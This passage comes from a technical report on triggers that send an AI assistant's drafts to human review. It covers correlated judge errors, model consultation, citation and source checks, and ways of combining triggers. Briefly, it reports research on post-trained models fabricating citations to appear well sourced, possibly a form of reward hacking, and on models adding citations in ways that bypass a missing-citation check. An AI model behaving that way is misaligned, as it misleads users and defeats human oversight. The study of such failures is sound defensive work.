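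The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% if they had voted independently. Using judges from different families helped little. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families.

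Agreement was much weaker evidence than it would be from independent judges. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Disagreement still identified the riskier items, since the majority vote was wrong on 36.9% of those with any dissent. A gate that released only unanimous verdicts would have missed 29 of the panel's 280 errors, but it would have deferred 681 of the 1,000 items.

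All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. On 22 of these, they split between the two wrong labels, so a trigger that compares their answers would still have fired. A panel can therefore agree on a wrong answer, and so fail to trigger deferral, much less often than all its members are wrong.

People often disagree about how such sentences relate, so some of these errors were defensible readings. Ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because on a set of 1,000 items with fixed right answers, the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes.

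### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

The effective number of votes accounts only for correlations between pairs of models, which do not determine how often three or more models fail together. The table gives two invented sets of results for three models on the same 1,000 questions.

| Outcome | Questions in case 1 | Questions in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three models wrong | 0 | 20 |
| Exactly two wrong | 60 | 0 |
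| Exactly one wrong | 180 | 240 |
| All three right | 760 | 740 |

Suppose the 60 questions in case 1 are split equally among the three possible pairs of models, and the questions with one error are split equally among the models. In both cases, each model is then wrong on 100 questions, both models in each pair are wrong on 20, and the correlation between their errors is 0.11. If one model writes the drafts and the other two check them, at least one checker has the right answer for every wrong draft in case 1. In case 2, both checkers are wrong on 20 of the 100 wrong drafts, and the gate misses all 20 if the three models' answers match.

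For two models, the two error rates and one correlation determine the probability of every combination of right and wrong answers. There are four combinations, whose probabilities add up to 1, so three numbers are enough. Three models have eight combinations and need seven numbers, but the error rates and pairwise correlations supply only six. The missing number is the rate at which all three fail, and more numbers are missing with each added model.

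Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem. This happened on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A simulation that used the correlation between every pair of models predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, but even the lower end is above the prediction.

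Chen explains the excess with a simple model of shared difficulty. A fraction π of the questions defeats every model, and on the rest each model fails independently with probability α. The joint failure rate for m models is then

π + (1 − π)αᵐ.

With π = 0.05 and α = 0.20, the joint failure rate is 8.8% for two models and 5.0% for ten, and adding more models cannot bring it below 5%. The measured results have a similar pattern. A simpler prediction, based on the average correlation, matched the measured joint failure rate for pairs, but when all 67 models were taken together, the measured rate was about 2.5 times the prediction.

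The best single model in the pool got 54 of the 330 problems wrong, and the other 66 models also failed on 17 of those 54, or 31%. Comparing all 67 answers would miss at most those 17 errors. It would miss an error only if every model gave the same wrong answer, and Chen counted wrong answers without checking whether they matched.

The format of the questions has a large effect on these figures. When 52 models answered 130 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each question right. Chen then removed the options and had models write their own answers to questions from the same set. Every model was wrong on 10 of 79 questions (12.7%). With four options and dozens of models, at least one model will usually pick the right option even by guessing.

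The office's assistant writes its answers without a list of options to choose from, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often all its models would be wrong on the same question. These tests may also overstate how often the wrong answers would match, because a written answer is not limited to three wrong options.

### Why self-consistent errors seem to overlap so little

These results seem to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1 70B shared only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. Much of the difference arises because each figure is calculated from a different set of cases.

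| Source | Cases it starts with | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Questions both models got wrong | Same wrong answer | 42% and 60% |
| Manrique and colleagues | Models that failed a question | Same wrong option | 87% |
| Manrique and colleagues | All questions | All 15 models wrong | 1.6% |
| Chen | All maths problems | All 67 models wrong | 5.2% |
| Tan and colleagues | One model's self-consistent errors | Second model consistently makes the same error | 9.6% |

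The 9.6% is the closest of these to a miss rate, because it is the share of one model's errors on which the second model is wrong in the same way. It therefore covers both parts of the miss-rate formula, while the 42% and 60% figures cover only the second part, how often the answers match when both models are wrong. If a second model is wrong on 25% of the first model's errors and the wrong answers match 42% of the time, the overlap is 10.5%. The overlap can therefore be low even when the models often give the same wrong answer on questions they both miss.

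The office will probably still miss more than 9.6% of its self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues counted an error as shared only if the second model repeated it consistently, but a gate that compares one answer from each model can also miss errors that the second model makes only some of the time. They also paired a model with a much larger one from another family, which makes shared errors less likely. Current models are more accurate than either, and Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their wrong answers. However, Tan and colleagues used short free-text answers, which resemble the office's drafts more than multiple-choice answers do.

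### Choosing the second model

A different model family is an obvious choice for the second model, but its accuracy can matter more. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged the same true-or-false claims. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the covariance formula for joint silence becomes

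p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The paper uses "false agreement" to mean the share of false claims that both models accept. If both error rates are 20% and the correlation between the errors is 0.36, false agreement is 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving the second model's error rate reduces it to 6.3%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, using probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, errors had an average correlation of 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. False agreement was only slightly lower across families with that probe (8.9% against 9.8%), and slightly higher with another kind (8.9% against 8.4%). False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the office would learn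 more by testing a few candidate pairs on its own questions than by choosing according to family.

The models' ordinary yes-or-no outputs could also agree on many false claims. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair accepted were false. The office's share should be lower, because a tenth of its drafts are false, compared with half of the claims in that test.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The gate gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. But the check misses the error if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. For example, two models relying on the outdated appeals page would both accept "the limit is 30 days" and reject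 "the limit is longer than 30 days".

The models' training histories also affect how much they disagree. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, examined ensembles, groups of models whose predictions a system combines. They split the average member's avoidable prediction error into two parts:

average member's error = disagreement among members + error of the combined prediction.

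The second part includes the errors that all members share, which disagreement cannot reveal. Both parts shrink as models grow, but disagreement shrinks more slowly, so it accounts for a growing share of the error. For pairs of similar-sized Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces disagreement by about 24% and the remaining error by about 47%.

This is encouraging for an office that upgrades its models, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how well models predict the next token of ordinary text, not how often they give wrong answers. Their result can be true even though more accurate models give the same answer more often when both are wrong, because such models may also both be wrong on fewer questions.

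They also found that models disagree less when they share more training before splitting into separate versions. Two fine-tuned versions of the same base model are therefore probably a poor pair for a gate, even if different companies sell them.

### Reading the votes before the models consult

Some systems have several models discuss a question before settling on an answer. The discussion makes their agreement much less useful as a trigger. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) measured this on 1,272 questions from US medical licensing exams and 2,000 Vietnamese medical questions.

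In the main runs, three copies of one model took the roles of different specialists. Each analysed the question separately and voted. Another call summarised their analyses in a short report, and each copy read it and voted again. A last call chose the final answer. The process took nine calls per question. Nguyen and colleagues repeated it with three different models and used both sets of votes to predict whether the final answer was wrong.

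Agreement had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.69 before consultation, depending on the model and question set, and between 0.54 and 0.57 afterwards. In every case, the copies were unanimous more often after consultation. With Qwen3-32B, for example, the share of US questions with unanimous votes rose from 81.2% to 96.8%. The table shows how often the final answer was right when the votes after consultation were unanimous.

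| Model | US questions, 3–0 at first | US questions, 2–1 at first | Vietnamese questions, 3–0 at first | Vietnamese questions, 2–1 at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89.8% | 59.1% | 79.7% | 50.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.1% | 62.7% | 76.0% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0% | 57.5% | 66.5% | 41.9% |

Answers with the same last votes can have very different risks of error depending on their first votes, but a gate that uses only the last votes gives them all the same score. For Qwen3-32B on the US questions, when the first votes determined which 80% of answers to release, 10.2% of the released answers were wrong. With the last votes, 15.5% were wrong, only slightly below the 16.7% error rate without any deferral.

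Consultation did this damage because copies that were right also changed their votes. When one copy disagreed with the other two, it adopted their answer in 59% to 72% of cases where it was right and in 63% to 78% of cases where it was wrong. Nguyen and colleagues simulated consultation in which only wrong dissenters switched. Unanimity rose about as much, but the AUROC stayed between 0.61 and 0.68.

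Using three different models didn't prevent the problem. On the Vietnamese questions, the votes of a mixed group of Qwen3-32B and the two Llama models were initially more informative than those of three copies of Qwen. Before consultation, the mixed group was unanimous on 39.6% of the questions and right on 86.3% of those. After consultation, it was unanimous on 78.9% and right on 73.5% of those, and the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.68 to 0.57. Unanimous wrong answers rose from 5.4% to 20.9% of all questions.

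The gate should therefore use the votes the models cast before they see each other's work. If the office uses a second model both to check drafts and to improve them, that model should answer the question before it sees the draft, and the gate should keep that answer even if the model later changes it. Checking the first votes can also save money. When Nguyen and colleagues skipped the consultation for questions with unanimous first votes, accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the full process, and the average number of calls fell from nine to between 4.5 and 7.0.

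The study covered multiple-choice exams, open models with at most 70 billion parameters and a single round of discussion, so the loss may differ for current models that write full answers. The office can measure this loss by recording both sets of votes and comparing how well each predicts the errors its reviewers find.

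## Triggers from missing citations and other fixed checks

The triggers covered so far all depend on a trained model to embed the question, repeat the answer or vote on it. A fixed check uses ordinary code, so it gives the same result every time and can't misread a passage the way a language model can. But the code can only compare what someone has recorded in a form it can match, such as a passage number, a quotation or the date a rule ended.

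### One draft and six checks

Suppose that on 1 April the office changed the appeal period from 30 days to 60 for all letters sent from that day. A claimant whose decision letter has the date 3 September asks how long she has to appeal. The search returns the old page as passage P1, and the assistant drafts this answer:

> You have 30 days to appeal (P1). Your letter is dated 3 September, so we must receive your appeal by 3 October (P1). The guidance says you must "appeal within 30 days of the date on your letter" (P1). You can appeal online or by post.

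The gate can put the draft through a ladder of six checks, which get harder to automate towards the top.

1. Does each factual claim carry a citation? The last sentence has none, so this check fires.
2. Is the cited passage among those the search returned? P1 is.
3. Does the quoted text occur in it word for word? It does.
4. Do the numbers, dates and sums match? P1 says 30 days, and 30 days after 3 September is 3 October.
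5. Was the document in force on the date that matters? The record for P1 ends on 1 April, so this check fires.
6. Does the passage support the claim? P1 supports everything the draft cites it for.

The deadline is wrong by a month, and only the fifth check fires because of that error. The first check fires on a sentence that is probably true.

Code can run the first five checks:

```
for each sentence s in the draft:
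    ids = citations attached to s
    if ids is empty:
        if needs_citation(s): fire("no citation", s)
        continue
    if any id in ids is not in retrieved_ids:
        fire("passage not retrieved", s)
        continue
    text = combined text of the cited passages
    for each quotation q in s:
        if clean(q) does not occur in clean(text):
            fire("quotation not found", s)
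    for each number or date n in s:
        if n is not in text, question or checked_sums:
            fire("number not found", s)
    for each cited passage p:
        if case_date < p.start or case_date >= p.end:
            fire("not in force", s)
```

The function `clean` removes differences in capitals, spacing and quotation marks. `checked_sums` holds the results of calculations, such as a start date plus a number of days, that the model wrote in a set form and the code repeated and confirmed. `case_date` is the date on the claimant's letter, and the start and end dates come from the office's document records.

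| Check | Catches | Wrongly passes | Causes of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation present | Invented claims without a source | Any wrong claim with a citation | Sentences that need no source, faulty splitting |
| Passage retrieved | Invented or mistyped passage numbers | A real passage that says something else | Passage numbers in an unexpected format |
| Quotation matches | Altered or invented quotations | An exact quotation that omits a condition | Paraphrase inside quotation marks |
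| Numbers, dates and sums match | Changed figures, bad arithmetic | A figure that belongs to a different rule | "Two weeks" where the page says 14 days |
| Document in force | Outdated pages with a recorded end date | Outdated pages that nobody has marked | Amendments that changed only the wording |
| Passage supports claim | Misread passages | Wrong pages that the model read correctly | Paraphrase, claims cut off from their context |

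### Which sentences need a citation

The weakest part of the code is `needs_citation`. A simple version looks for numbers, dates and words such as "must" or "can". It would skip "I'm sorry to hear that", but it would flag "You can call us if anything is unclear", which needs no source. Splitting the text into sentences causes more false alarms. If the code ends a sentence at every full stop, it cuts "You have 30 days under reg. 12 (P1)" in two, and the half with the deadline has no citation.

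Writers also often put one citation at the end of several sentences. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a citation as covering all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. This rule prevents many false alarms, but it makes the result depend on sentence order. If the draft mentioned appealing online or by post before its last citation instead of after it, the trigger would not fire, even though the model would have no better evidence for that sentence.

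A claim can also lack a citation even though the model's inputs support it. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied research agents, in which several models search the web, pass notes to one another and write a long report with citations. They separated hallucinations, which the writing model's inputs did not support, from text that was faithful to its inputs but had missing or incomplete citations. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the main agent introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. Only about 31% of that agent's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. Telling the main agent not to use uncited notes, and giving it raw extracts from the sources instead of summaries, raised the share of properly supported claims by 5 percentage points.

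Nobody seems to have measured whether an answer without a citation is more likely to be wrong. The nearest evidence is from *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), which tested 33 models on 500 questions from Thai court cases. For the average model, answers whose citations closely matched the court's scored 2.3 points higher out of 10 than answers that cited none of the sections of law the court cited. But answers in the second group may have cited other sections. The grader also saw the citations and gave credit for correct ones, so part of the gap comes from the grading.

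The office can check whether missing citations predict errors in its own system by grading a sample of cited and uncited drafts. Suppose 10% of all drafts are wrong and 60 drafts a day lack a citation. If 6 of those 60 are wrong, the trigger does no better than picking drafts at random. If 24 are wrong, the reviews are well worth doing, because a random set of 60 would contain only about 6 wrong drafts.

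### Models that always cite

The missing-citation trigger works only if the model sometimes leaves out a citation. Suppose 24 of the 60 uncited drafts are wrong, and the office then tells the model to cite a passage for every claim. If the model complies, the trigger stops firing, and those 24 wrong answers go out with citations unless the instruction also improves them or another trigger catches them.

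*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Zhao, Tang and Qian, 2026) tested how models respond to such a demand. Four models answered 144 questions without search, and the prompts asked for exactly five or eight references per answer. The models nearly always supplied about the number requested, for a total of 17,443 references. But a lookup in two scholarly databases confirmed at most 47.5% of any model's references as real under any version of the prompt.

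When the prompt added a range of publication years, the models still followed instructions, but their references got worse. Claude Sonnet still gave five references per answer, and only 1.5% of them fell outside the range, but the share the lookup confirmed dropped from 38.1% to 11.9%. A check on the number, format and dates of the references would have passed nearly all of them. Some of the unconfirmed references were real, though probably not many. Among 35 the lookup could not resolve, people found 4 real ones and 16 fabrications. These were older models working from memory. A model that can cite only from a short list of retrieved passages would more likely cite a real passage that doesn't support the claim.

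Training may have a similar effect. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with post-trained versions, which have also learned to follow instructions and give answers that evaluators prefer. Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%, and the post-trained models fabricated more when the prompt asked for sources. Naboulsi also trained an evaluator only on surface features of citations. It scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output had more citations. These results would be expected if training had rewarded models for appearing well sourced, but Naboulsi's verdict on that explanation is "possibly, but not proven", because proving it would require changing the reward during training.

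The office can keep some of the signal by letting the model write "no source found" beside a claim and setting the gate to trigger on that phrase. Setiawan's small models nearly always declined when the passages lacked an answer and the prompt allowed them to say so, which suggests that models will often use such an option. After any change to the prompt or the model, the office should also compare the share of uncited drafts and the error rate among cited drafts with the earlier figures. If the uncited share falls and the error rate rises, the model has probably started adding citations to claims it previously left uncited.

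### Checking that a source exists

The second check is easy for the benefits office because the assistant may cite only passages that the search returned. The code has the complete list, so a passage number that isn't on it is an error. Systems that cite the open web or the research literature have no complete list, and a real source can be missing from a database.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. Its benchmark has 2,526 bibliography entries, of which 1,036 are real and the rest are fabricated in 14 different ways. Some have an invented DOI, the permanent identifier that many publications carry. Others combine a real DOI with another paper's details, swap two papers' authors, or change one or two words of a real title. The table gives results for 1,119 of the entries. The last column is calculated from the first two and assumes that 2%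 of references are fake, which the researchers consider realistic for conference submissions.

| Verifier | Fakes detected | Real references flagged | Flags that are correct at 2% fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
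| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |
| Rule-based tool, then Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

The DOI lookup is the only purely fixed check in the table, and it misses nearly four fifths of the fake references. It tests only whether the DOI resolves, so an invented reference with a real DOI passes.

With access to databases, GPT-5.1 found more fake references but also raised more false alarms. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although each database covers only part of the literature. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger recommend flagging a reference only if every database lacks it or if its details conflict with a record. The system in the last row avoids most of the problem because ordinary code settles the clear cases and only the uncertain ones go to a model. However, Kim and colleagues developed the rule-based tool alongside the benchmark, so it would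 probably perform worse elsewhere.

Models that judge from memory whether a source exists are also more likely to wrongly flag new ones. On papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1 flagged 75.9% of the real references, up from 41.1%. An office that used such a model to check whether guidance pages exist would get the most false alarms on its newest pages, which are the ones claimants should hear about.

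*GhostCite* (2026) found even worse results when it gave 13 models web search and asked them to sort 50 valid and 50 invalid references. The models averaged 38% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing. The only model that beat guessing caught all the invalid references but also flagged 88% of the valid ones. Sonnet 4.6 did far better on HALLMARK, so some models can do the job reasonably well, but that doesn't mean an office's own model can.

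Conferences have run such checks on papers. ICLR (2026), a machine-learning conference with 19,525 submissions, used a system that extracted references and looked them up in several databases and on the web. It reports a "significant false positive rate" but gives no figure. The false positives arose partly because authors had translated foreign titles into English. At least three people reviewed every paper with a flagged reference before ICLR rejected any of them. The language-technology conference ACL also had experts confirm each automatic flag, and found non-existent references in more than 100 papers it had already accepted.

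*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compared five tools on 104 references, 33 of them bad, from three documents. RefChecker missed only 1 bad reference but flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. HalluCiteChecker had the fewest false alarms, at 20, but missed 15 bad references. HalRef flagged 53 good references and missed 9 bad ones. Badalova and Mayr trace the failures to software that extracted references wrongly from PDF files, incomplete records and gaps in the databases. The sample is small, and 26 of the bad references came from one document, but an office could meet the same problems in its own records.

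A lookup must also compare the right fields. In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran one checker on 100 known fake references from published papers. It rated 66 as likely fabricated, 28 as partial matches and 6 as verified. Many of the fakes had titles that closely resembled real ones, and the listed authors were usually the sign that they were fake. The checker gave the title 60% of the weight, and when it found no authors or journal in a reference, it used the title's score for those fields. A fake with a real title and nothing else could therefore get a perfect score. The same reference could also get different results in different runs, because the tool used a language model to extract the fields and only the later steps were fixed.

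Commercial tools also miss many fakes. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that GPTZero's checker missed 28% of the fake or erroneous references collected from real manuscripts, flagging 338 of 467.

### How often AI systems cite sources that don't exist

Web search reduces invented references but doesn't eliminate them. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses cited by ten commercial models and research agents, most of them from 2025 or earlier. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses didn't work, and 3% to 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages. The researchers counted this second group as invented. The two research agents together invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the models with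 ordinary search.

Giving the models a tool to test their own links cut the share of dead links from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing links that had already failed, and 7.5% of its final links were dead.

The strongest models of late 2026 rarely invent legal sources, even without search. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked every section of Thai law that their models cited from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. The worst open model invented 53.0%. Checking that cited sources exist is still useful for an office that runs a small open model, but the check will rarely flag an answer from a frontier model.

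An existence check will also miss most bad citations, because a source can exist and still be the wrong one. Manrique and colleagues classified 5,140 citations to Colombian law that 15 models had made without internet access. Only 53.2% were correct. Another 45.2% named a real law that did not support the claim, and 1.6% named one that doesn't exist, so an existence check would have caught about 3% of the bad citations. Legal research tools with retrieval do better, but *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial ones still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

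### Quotations and numbers

An exact quotation can mislead if it leaves out a condition. Suppose the page reads "You must appeal within 30 days of the date on your letter, unless you were in hospital". A draft that quotes only the first part passes the third check, but gives a claimant who was in hospital the wrong deadline. Hirsch and colleagues checked for this problem in two research agents that copied extracts word for word from web pages. The full page did not support the extract in 3.8% of 189 cases for one agent and 6.4% of 110 for the other. These rates were far lower than for most of the text the agents wrote in their own words, so prompting for quotations has some benefit beyond making the draft easier to check.

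The number check has a larger gap for type B errors. If P1 gives claimants 30 days to appeal and 14 days to send evidence, the draft "You have 14 days to appeal (P1)" passes because the number 14 occurs in P1. To catch this error, the office could keep a table of its most important figures, with one row per rule, and compare the draft's deadline with the entry for appeals. That works for a few dozen common rules but would be a lot of work for a whole collection, and it can go wrong if the code matches a question to the wrong row.

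Calculations also depend on conventions that a developer has to write into the code. If the office counts the date on the letter as day one, the 30-day deadline is 2 October, not 3 October. A developer who misunderstands the convention may put the same mistake into both the model's instructions and the check, and the model and the check will then give the same wrong date.

### Checking that a rule was in force

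The fifth check, the only one on the ladder aimed at type C errors, has to compare a page's recorded dates with the day that determines which rule applies. In the office's example, a claimant whose letter came on 20 March, before the rule changed, still has only 30 days. If the check used today's date instead, it would flag a correct answer from the old page and pass a wrong one from the new page.

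Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. A woman in Thailand died without children, a spouse or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. In 2014 the court refused, because the law at the time did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model given today's text answers that the sister can claim and cites the same section as the court, so a check on the section number would pass that answer.

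Their larger experiment gave 13 open models the correct sections of law, once in the version in force at the time and once in the current version. On 428 questions where an amendment had changed the relevant rule, using the current version lowered the score by 0.45 points out of 10. The match between the models' citations and the court's, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.04. The score fell by 0.79 points when the law had since been repealed and the current text contained nothing to cite. An office that deletes its old pages can expect a similar problem with older cases. It's better to keep the pages, record their dates and have the search select the version that applies.

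On another 331 questions, the amendment had changed only the wording, and the models scored no lower when they read the current text. A check that fired whenever the model had the wrong version would have raised a false alarm on these questions, which made up 44% of the 759 with amended law. The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it matters, because small edits that changed a rule also lowered scores. The office could instead ask whoever updates a page to record whether the rule changed.

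### Checking that the passage supports the claim

Suppose P1 had said "We normally refuse appeals that arrive after 30 days". A person can see that this supports "You have 30 days to appeal", but the two sentences share few words, and no simple rule connects them. The last check therefore usually needs a model to judge whether the passage supports the claim. Unlike a test for sufficient context, which only checks whether the passages could answer the question, this check examines what the draft says. It is not a fixed check, because the result depends on the office's choice of model, prompt wording and cut-off.

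Unsupported citations are common enough to make such a check worth having. Onweller and colleagues had 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, write research reports. For the commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attached to them. The supported share fell with more searching, from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6 as the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150. The links stayed as good.

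Those figures probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. The model that judged support counted uncertain cases as unsupported, and the rule that lets one citation cover several earlier sentences can match a sentence to a page the writer never meant as its source. The reports also drew on the open web, so an office that writes short answers from a few passages should do better. But results are poor in other settings too. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), about 42% of a small research agent's cited claims were unsupported even in the best configuration. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites a medical audit in which up to 90% of models' answers lacked full support from their sources.

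The number of unsupported citations an office finds depends heavily on the verifier. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five verifiers on the same set of answers and got unsupported-citation rates from about 3% to about 18%. They also tested the verifiers on 208 claim-passage pairs that people had labelled.

| Verifier | Supported claims flagged | Unsupported claims missed |
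|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 10% | 46% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 8% |
| RAGAS | 70% | 4% |
| DeBERTa, an inference model | 75% | 3% |

Much of the difference comes from how strict each verifier is by default. Three of them give a score, so the user can move the cut-off, and their AUROCs were between 0.87 and 0.90. The 3-billion-parameter AttrScore separated the two groups as well as GPT-4o did, and it runs on a local machine. But the verifiers often flagged different citations. For any two of the three, only about 27% to 30% of their combined flags fell on citations that both had flagged. An office that replaces its verifier will therefore send a largely different set of drafts to reviewers, even if the number stays the same.

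Goo and colleagues propose setting the cut-off with citations that people have already judged unsupported. Suppose the office has 99 of these and wants to catch at least 90% of future ones. It uses the 90th-lowest verifier support score as the cut-off and flags every new citation that scores the same or lower. In general, with n labelled examples and a tolerated miss rate α, the cut-off is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. The method guarantees the target catch rate on average if new unsupported citations resemble the old ones. It does not limit false alarms, and the catch rate drops if the new citations are harder to judge.

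A support checker can also repeat the answering model's misreading. Gorbett and Jana's small verifiers did barely better than guessing when they gave yes-or-no verdicts on trivia answers, so there is little reason to expect a small checker to avoid this problem. A stronger checker should do better, but the office would still need to test it on its own type B errors before counting it as an independent trigger.

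Even a perfect support checker can pass an answer that rests on the wrong sources. In the configuration with the best citation support in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, 58.1% of the small agent's cited claims were supported, but the agent found only 39.6% of the papers it should have cited. The claimant's draft has the same weakness, because P1 fully supports the wrong deadline.

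## Combining triggers that miss different errors

No trigger covered so far catches all three types of error, and several mostly catch the same type. Combining triggers helps only if they miss different errors.

| Family | When its result is available | Extra cost per question | Errors it can catch | Main false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval scores and passage checks | Before the draft | Almost none for scores, a model call for a sufficiency rating | Type A, unless a passage is on topic but lacks the rule | Questions the model can answer from memory, rules copied onto many pages |
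| Disagreement among samples or models | After the extra answers | Nine more drafts for ten samples, one for a second model | Type B, and type A if the invented answers vary | One answer in different words, a second model that is wrong |
| Fixed checks | After the draft | Almost none, but some need good document records | Type A if the draft lacks a citation, type C if the records show end dates | Sentences that need no source, amendments that changed only the wording |

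### Why published AUROCs cannot rank triggers

Published AUROCs come from different tasks, so the triggers with the highest figures may not be the best choice for an office. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran 11 detectors with the same Llama model on several datasets. A detector that compares sampled answers scored 0.790 on the GSM8K maths problems and 0.580 on questions about scientists. One that checks answers against reference text scored 0.987 on the questions about scientists when it had their full profiles, but 0.506 on GSM8K. Results can also differ for the same method and dataset. Semantic entropy scored 0.503 on GSM8K in these tests, while Pishehvar and colleagues measured 0.871 with a smaller model.

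Tong and colleagues attribute the changing order to the mix of error causes in each dataset. They labelled 47.6% of the model's errors on trivia questions as cases where it had learned something false, compared with 7.2% on GSM8K. Their labelling rules differed between datasets, so these shares are rough.

Models with similar overall scores on the same material can make very different errors. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested models that check whether an answer conflicts with its source or goes beyond it. Perplexity's decision model and OpenAI's gpt-6-sol had almost the same balanced accuracy, about 82.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad answers caught and the share of good answers passed. Perplexity's model missed 31.5% of the bad answers and flagged 3.2% of the good ones, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and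 flagged 28.8%. At those rates, the benefits office would defer 97 drafts a day and miss 32 errors with Perplexity's model, or defer 353 and miss 6 with gpt-6-sol.

### Deferring when any trigger fires

Suppose the office's 100 daily errors are 40 of type A, 40 of type B and 20 of type C. The office has three triggers, which fire at these invented rates.

| Trigger | Type A | Type B | Type C | Right drafts |
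|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Disagreement | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Citation check | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.05 |

The simplest rule defers a draft when any trigger fires. If the triggers fire independently within each error type, they all miss a type A error with probability 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.028, or about 1 error in 40. For type B, the probability is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.063, or between 2 and 3 errors. The rule also misses all 20 type C errors, which have the same cause, bringing the total to about 24 missed errors a day.

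A second retrieval trigger with the same profile would catch only about 1 more error, because the first already catches most of the errors it can detect. A check on document dates that catches 15 of the 20 type C errors would add 15. The date check could have a much lower AUROC than the second retrieval trigger and still be far more useful to this gate.

The rule's weakness is its false alarms. If the triggers' false alarms are independent, at least one trigger fires on 1 − 0.9 × 0.92 × 0.95 = 21.3% of the correct drafts, or 192 of 900. Adding the 76 errors caught gives 268 deferrals, which is above the limit of 200. There would be fewer deferrals if long, complicated questions set off several triggers at once, because the false alarms would fall on fewer drafts. In the extreme case, they would fall only on the 90 correct drafts that set off the retrieval trigger.

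### Requiring two triggers or ranking the combinations

The office could instead defer a draft only when at least two triggers fire. This cuts deferrals to about 55, of which only 15 are correct drafts, but it misses about 60 errors. It also handles all drafts with a single trigger the same way, although the expected daily counts show that a draft is much riskier when only the disagreement trigger fires than when only the citation check fires.

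| Triggers that fire | Wrong drafts | Right drafts | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 8 | 0 | 95% |
| Retrieval and citation | 15 | 4 | 79% |
| Disagreement and citation | 10 | 3 | 76% |
| Retrieval and disagreement | 7 | 7 | 50% |
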